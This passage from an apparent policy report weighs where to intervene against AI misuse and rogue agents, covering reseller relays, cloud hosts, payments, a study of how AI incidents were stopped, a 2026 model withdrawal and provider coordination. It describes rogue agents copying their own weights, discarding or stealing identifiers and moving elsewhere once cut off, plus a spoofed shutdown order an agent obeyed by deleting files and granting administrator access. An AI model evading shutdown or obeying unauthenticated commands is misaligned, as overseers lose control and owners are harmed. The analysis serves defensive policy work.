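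Resellers are easy to find but easy to replace. Feldman reports that they advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. One person can set up a relay with ready-made open-source software, and one sales agent quoted by 元变量 was arranging bank loans a year earlier. Tech星球 reports that a price war has cut profits, small operators are leaving, and police have detained at least one. Extra costs might therefore close many relays, but newcomers need little money to open new ones. The best targets are probably the wholesalers that supply many relays. Closing relays indiscriminately would also cut off small businesses that use them for customer service or advertising copy.

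Cloud computing is a better target when the user needs a large model than when the model can run on a home computer. Sanctions could reach a host that refuses to cooperate, but bulletproof hosts, which ignore abuse complaints, have evaded sanctions by changing their names. Removing a model from a sharing site mainly makes it harder for beginners to find.

Payments matter at two points in AI misuse. A misuser may pay $20 for a chatbot subscription and collect $5,000 from a victim. Blocking the second payment is much more useful, but banks and cryptocurrency exchanges control it, not AI companies. A nudify site, by contrast, sells its service to the public and needs a convenient way to charge customers. Payment firms also have leverage over lawful sites, and Civitai cited their pressure when it banned models of real people. They have little leverage over a group that doesn't depend on sales,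 such as Kiwi Farms, which survived losing Mastercard, Visa and PayPal.

To arrest an operator, police must identify that person and often need another country's cooperation. If rogue agents have no human helper, there may be nobody to arrest.

Likely victims can also protect themselves, and these defences work whichever model the attacker uses. A software company that fixes a flaw stops attackers from exploiting it, whether they use open-weight or leading models. Perez proposes a delay before some of an agent's actions become irreversible, such as holding a transfer before settlement or keeping a deleted file recoverable. Similarly, a bank that held large transfers to new recipients would give a romance fraud victim time to reconsider. Changing AI providers doesn't help offenders get past these defences, but they may turn to less protected victims.

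The table compares these intervention points. No study has tested all of them for AI, so the ratings are judgments based on the evidence described so far.

| Intervention point | Likely displacement | Evidence | Cost to others | Against misuse | Against rogue agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | High for organised groups, lower for casual users | Company reports, crime forums and social media bans | Low, apart from mistaken bans | Best when only a leading model can do the task | Good if the agents depend on the account |
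| Keys | High if the user has spares | Reports of stolen keys and the July 2026 attack | Usually low | Ends one theft quickly | Good if defenders find every key |
| Resellers | High while relays are cheap to start | Market reports and MaxiDed's records | Potentially high | Moderate, and better against wholesalers | Limited |
| Cloud computing | Moderate for large models, high for small ones | Mostly bulletproof hosting | Moderate if lawful customers face checks | Good against people renting large models | Good, except on hacked machines |
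| Model-sharing sites | High among people with copies | Civitai's ban | Moderate | Mainly hinders casual users | Weak, since agents may copy their own weights |
| Payments | Moderate for public sales, high for extortion in cryptocurrency | Spam, counterfeit goods and booters | Moderate | Good against businesses that sell to the public | Useful only if the agents need to buy or sell |
| Operators | Low for a person in custody, but others may take over | Street-crime trials and botnet cases | Low if police have the right person | Strong but slow | Useful only if people support the agents |
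| Victims' defences | Moderate, towards weaker targets | Street crime and the Hugging Face attack | Expense and delay for the defended | Good with any model | Good locally, but the agents may continue elsewhere |

The best place to intervene therefore depends on the harm. For romance fraud, banks and dating sites can probably do more than a model company. For an attacker who needs the newest model, closing accounts and fixing software flaws look more promising. For agents running a closed model, the developer should stop the model and revoke the keys. Once agents have their own weights, cloud companies become more important, but the earlier population calculation shows that the number of copies could recover quickly if only some companies acted.

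### How people have stopped harmful AI so far

Institutions have stopped harmful AI far more often than automatic switches have. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The system was interrupted in 241 of them, or about 20%.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
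| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

The institutional stops total 209, or 87%. Microsoft, for instance, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. Perez did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete.

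Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have used an existing means of stopping the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. The pattern reversed for agentic systems, which here include self-driving cars and robots. Of the 35 agentic cases with something missing, 30 lacked the technical means and only five lacked authority, so new legal powers alone would have done little in most of them.

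Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, first coded the cases separately under rules Perez had set in advance. They agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements under set rules and personally decided those involving agents or physical harm. Perez also checked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. Two models can evidently make the same mistake, although the error rate may be lower in ordinary cases.

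The split between law and technology is less certain than the overall stop rate. Perez's rules classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, even though platforms cannot reliably screen such content before it appears. Someone who gave that problem more weight would classify many of these cases as technical. The database also covers only reported incidents, so it is less likely to include harms that someone quietly prevented.

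The main limitation for judging displacement is that the coding records whether a stop occurred, but not whether the harm later continued through another provider. The 20% is therefore the share of harms that were interrupted, and the share that ended for good may be much lower.

The law rarely requires anyone to stop an AI system. Of the 40 governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain binding stop requirements: two from China, two from Korea, and one each from the EU, California and Vietnam. Only three of the seven are aimed at a system in operation, and none covers the servers, processors or power supply that a deployment runs on. The survey leaves out measures against a single user, so we can learn little from it about when a company must ban a fraudster.

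Perez proposes that everyone who controls a part of an agentic system should be required to be able to stop it. Before deployment, they would agree on a binding plan for stopping their parts together. In an emergency, a public authority could also order cloud companies, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools to stop an activity. Each order would identify the activity, give reasons, limit disruption to others and expire unless renewed. Affected companies and users could seek prompt review.

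These duties should help most when one deployment is spread across several firms. They would do less to stop a banned person from opening a new account under a false name. The AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 but has not passed, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to suspend an account or shut down a model. It does not cover cloud companies.

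### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how much can be lost when a stop is broad. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

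Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards as its reason. Anthropic complied by cutting off everyone from the service, which Perez describes as used by hundreds of millions of people. Those who lost access included people using Mythos 5 to protect others.

Anthropic then trained a classifier, software that recognises and blocks certain requests, to stop the demonstrated bypass. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. The classifier was a much narrower measure than the withdrawal, which might have been unnecessary if the classifier had been ready on 12 June. A temporary stop can be worthwhile when the danger is serious and a narrower fix takes time to build. But Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and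 the government published no specific finding that would let outsiders judge the danger.

Withdrawing a model from all its users has to prevent a lot of harm to justify the cost. Suppose a model has 10,000 lawful users for every misuser, and each lawful user loses $1 a day when it disappears. If 60% of the misuse continues elsewhere and each act does as much harm as before, the withdrawal prevents 40% of the harm. The average misuser would then have to do $25,000 of damage a day for the withdrawal to break even. If all the misuse moved elsewhere, the withdrawal would prevent no harm and could not break even.

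Perez gives no figures on where the models' users went. Rival companies could check whether their sign-ups and use rose between 12 June and 1 July and fell afterwards. But a rise among lawful programmers would not show what hackers did, so the companies would have to count confirmed misuse separately.

### Coordination between providers

If providers ban misusers without warning each other, a banned group can keep going by moving from one provider to the next. Suppose five companies offer a good enough model, and each needs 30 days to notice a fraud group. A group that moves to the next company after every ban gets 150 days of access. If the first company warns the others, and each of them then recognises the group within two days of its arrival, the group gets 38 days. Coordination makes much less difference if the group can run a downloaded model on its own computer.

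Acting at the same moment matters even more against agents, because an agent that loses one tool may try another within seconds. Defenders need to find the connected accounts and keys first, then cut them off together. They also need to save the logs that show what an agent did. Perez points out that cutting the power can destroy them.

The response to the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008, shows that voluntary coordination can work. Antivirus companies, service providers and organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain the worm, and defenders took over its control channels. But a participant later said the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have quit. No instrument in Perez's survey requires firms that share an AI deployment to cooperate in stopping it.

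Sharing threat data helps companies recognise when they are dealing with the same offender. Technical details from one company helped another connect cases in the A2Z influence operation and the Hugging Face attack. Existing reporting laws are mostly too slow for this. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027. Both require notice within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither specifies what the recipient should do with the report. Under the EU's AI Act, a company using a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the system's provider before it tells the regulator. Perez proposes that the company tell both at once.

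Cloud companies could also check who their customers are before renting them many powerful processors. They could ask for identity or company documents, the real owner's name and the intended use, and look more closely if the payment or activity did not match what the customer had told them. These checks should make it harder for a banned seller to start again. But the video-drama firms that 元变量 described were registered companies, so documents alone might not have exposed them. A cloud company would also need to notice that a supposed film studio was passing requests from hundreds of outsiders to a language model.

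Agent identifiers, like number plates, would let a website's operator see which organisation is responsible for an agent and where to report a problem. A digital signature could make them hard to forge. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had carried identifiers, Hugging Face might have contacted OpenAI within hours. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the infrastructure that is still missing.

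A rogue agent could discard its identifier or steal another agent's. Identifiers would therefore be most useful once nearly all lawful agents carried them, because websites could then restrict agents without one. Commands to stop an agent need authentication too. Perez cites a case in which a stranger copied the display name of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and gave the stranger administrator privileges.

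### Privacy, competition and mistaken bans

Customer checks and shared data could expose people who have done nothing wrong. Passports that a company collects can be stolen in a breach, and a government could demand the names of dissidents who use AI. Companies can reduce these risks by checking only customers who rent large amounts of computing power, sharing details only from confirmed cases, and deleting those details after a fixed time. They rarely need to share the content of conversations. These limits don't fully protect a dissident whose government can compel a cloud company to hand over its records.

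Checks may also favour large companies. A programme that costs $1 million a year takes 0.01% of the revenue of a firm that earns $10 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Exempting small firms would give banned customers an obvious place to go, so it would be better to base the threshold for checks on how much computing power a customer rents, and to let small firms share a checking service. Large AI companies could also use a common blacklist to exclude a rival or a cheap reseller. They can limit this risk by sharing evidence instead of agreeing on whom to ban, and by letting outsiders audit the system.

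Mistakes become more serious when companies act on one another's decisions. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10,000 of whom misuse it. Its detection system flags 90% of the misusers but also 0.1% of everyone else. That is 9,000 misusers and almost 100,000 innocent people, so about 11 out of 12 flags are wrong. If every other company automatically copied the resulting bans, the innocent users would lose access everywhere.

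A second company can instead respond to the warning by checking its own evidence. Suppose everyone flagged also uses its service, and its detection system is equally accurate but makes errors independently. The second company would then confirm 8,100 of the misusers and only about 100 of the innocent people. In practice, the errors would overlap, because a security researcher who tests attack code looks suspicious to both companies. People therefore need a way to appeal to a human reviewer, and a company that reverses a ban should tell every company it warned.
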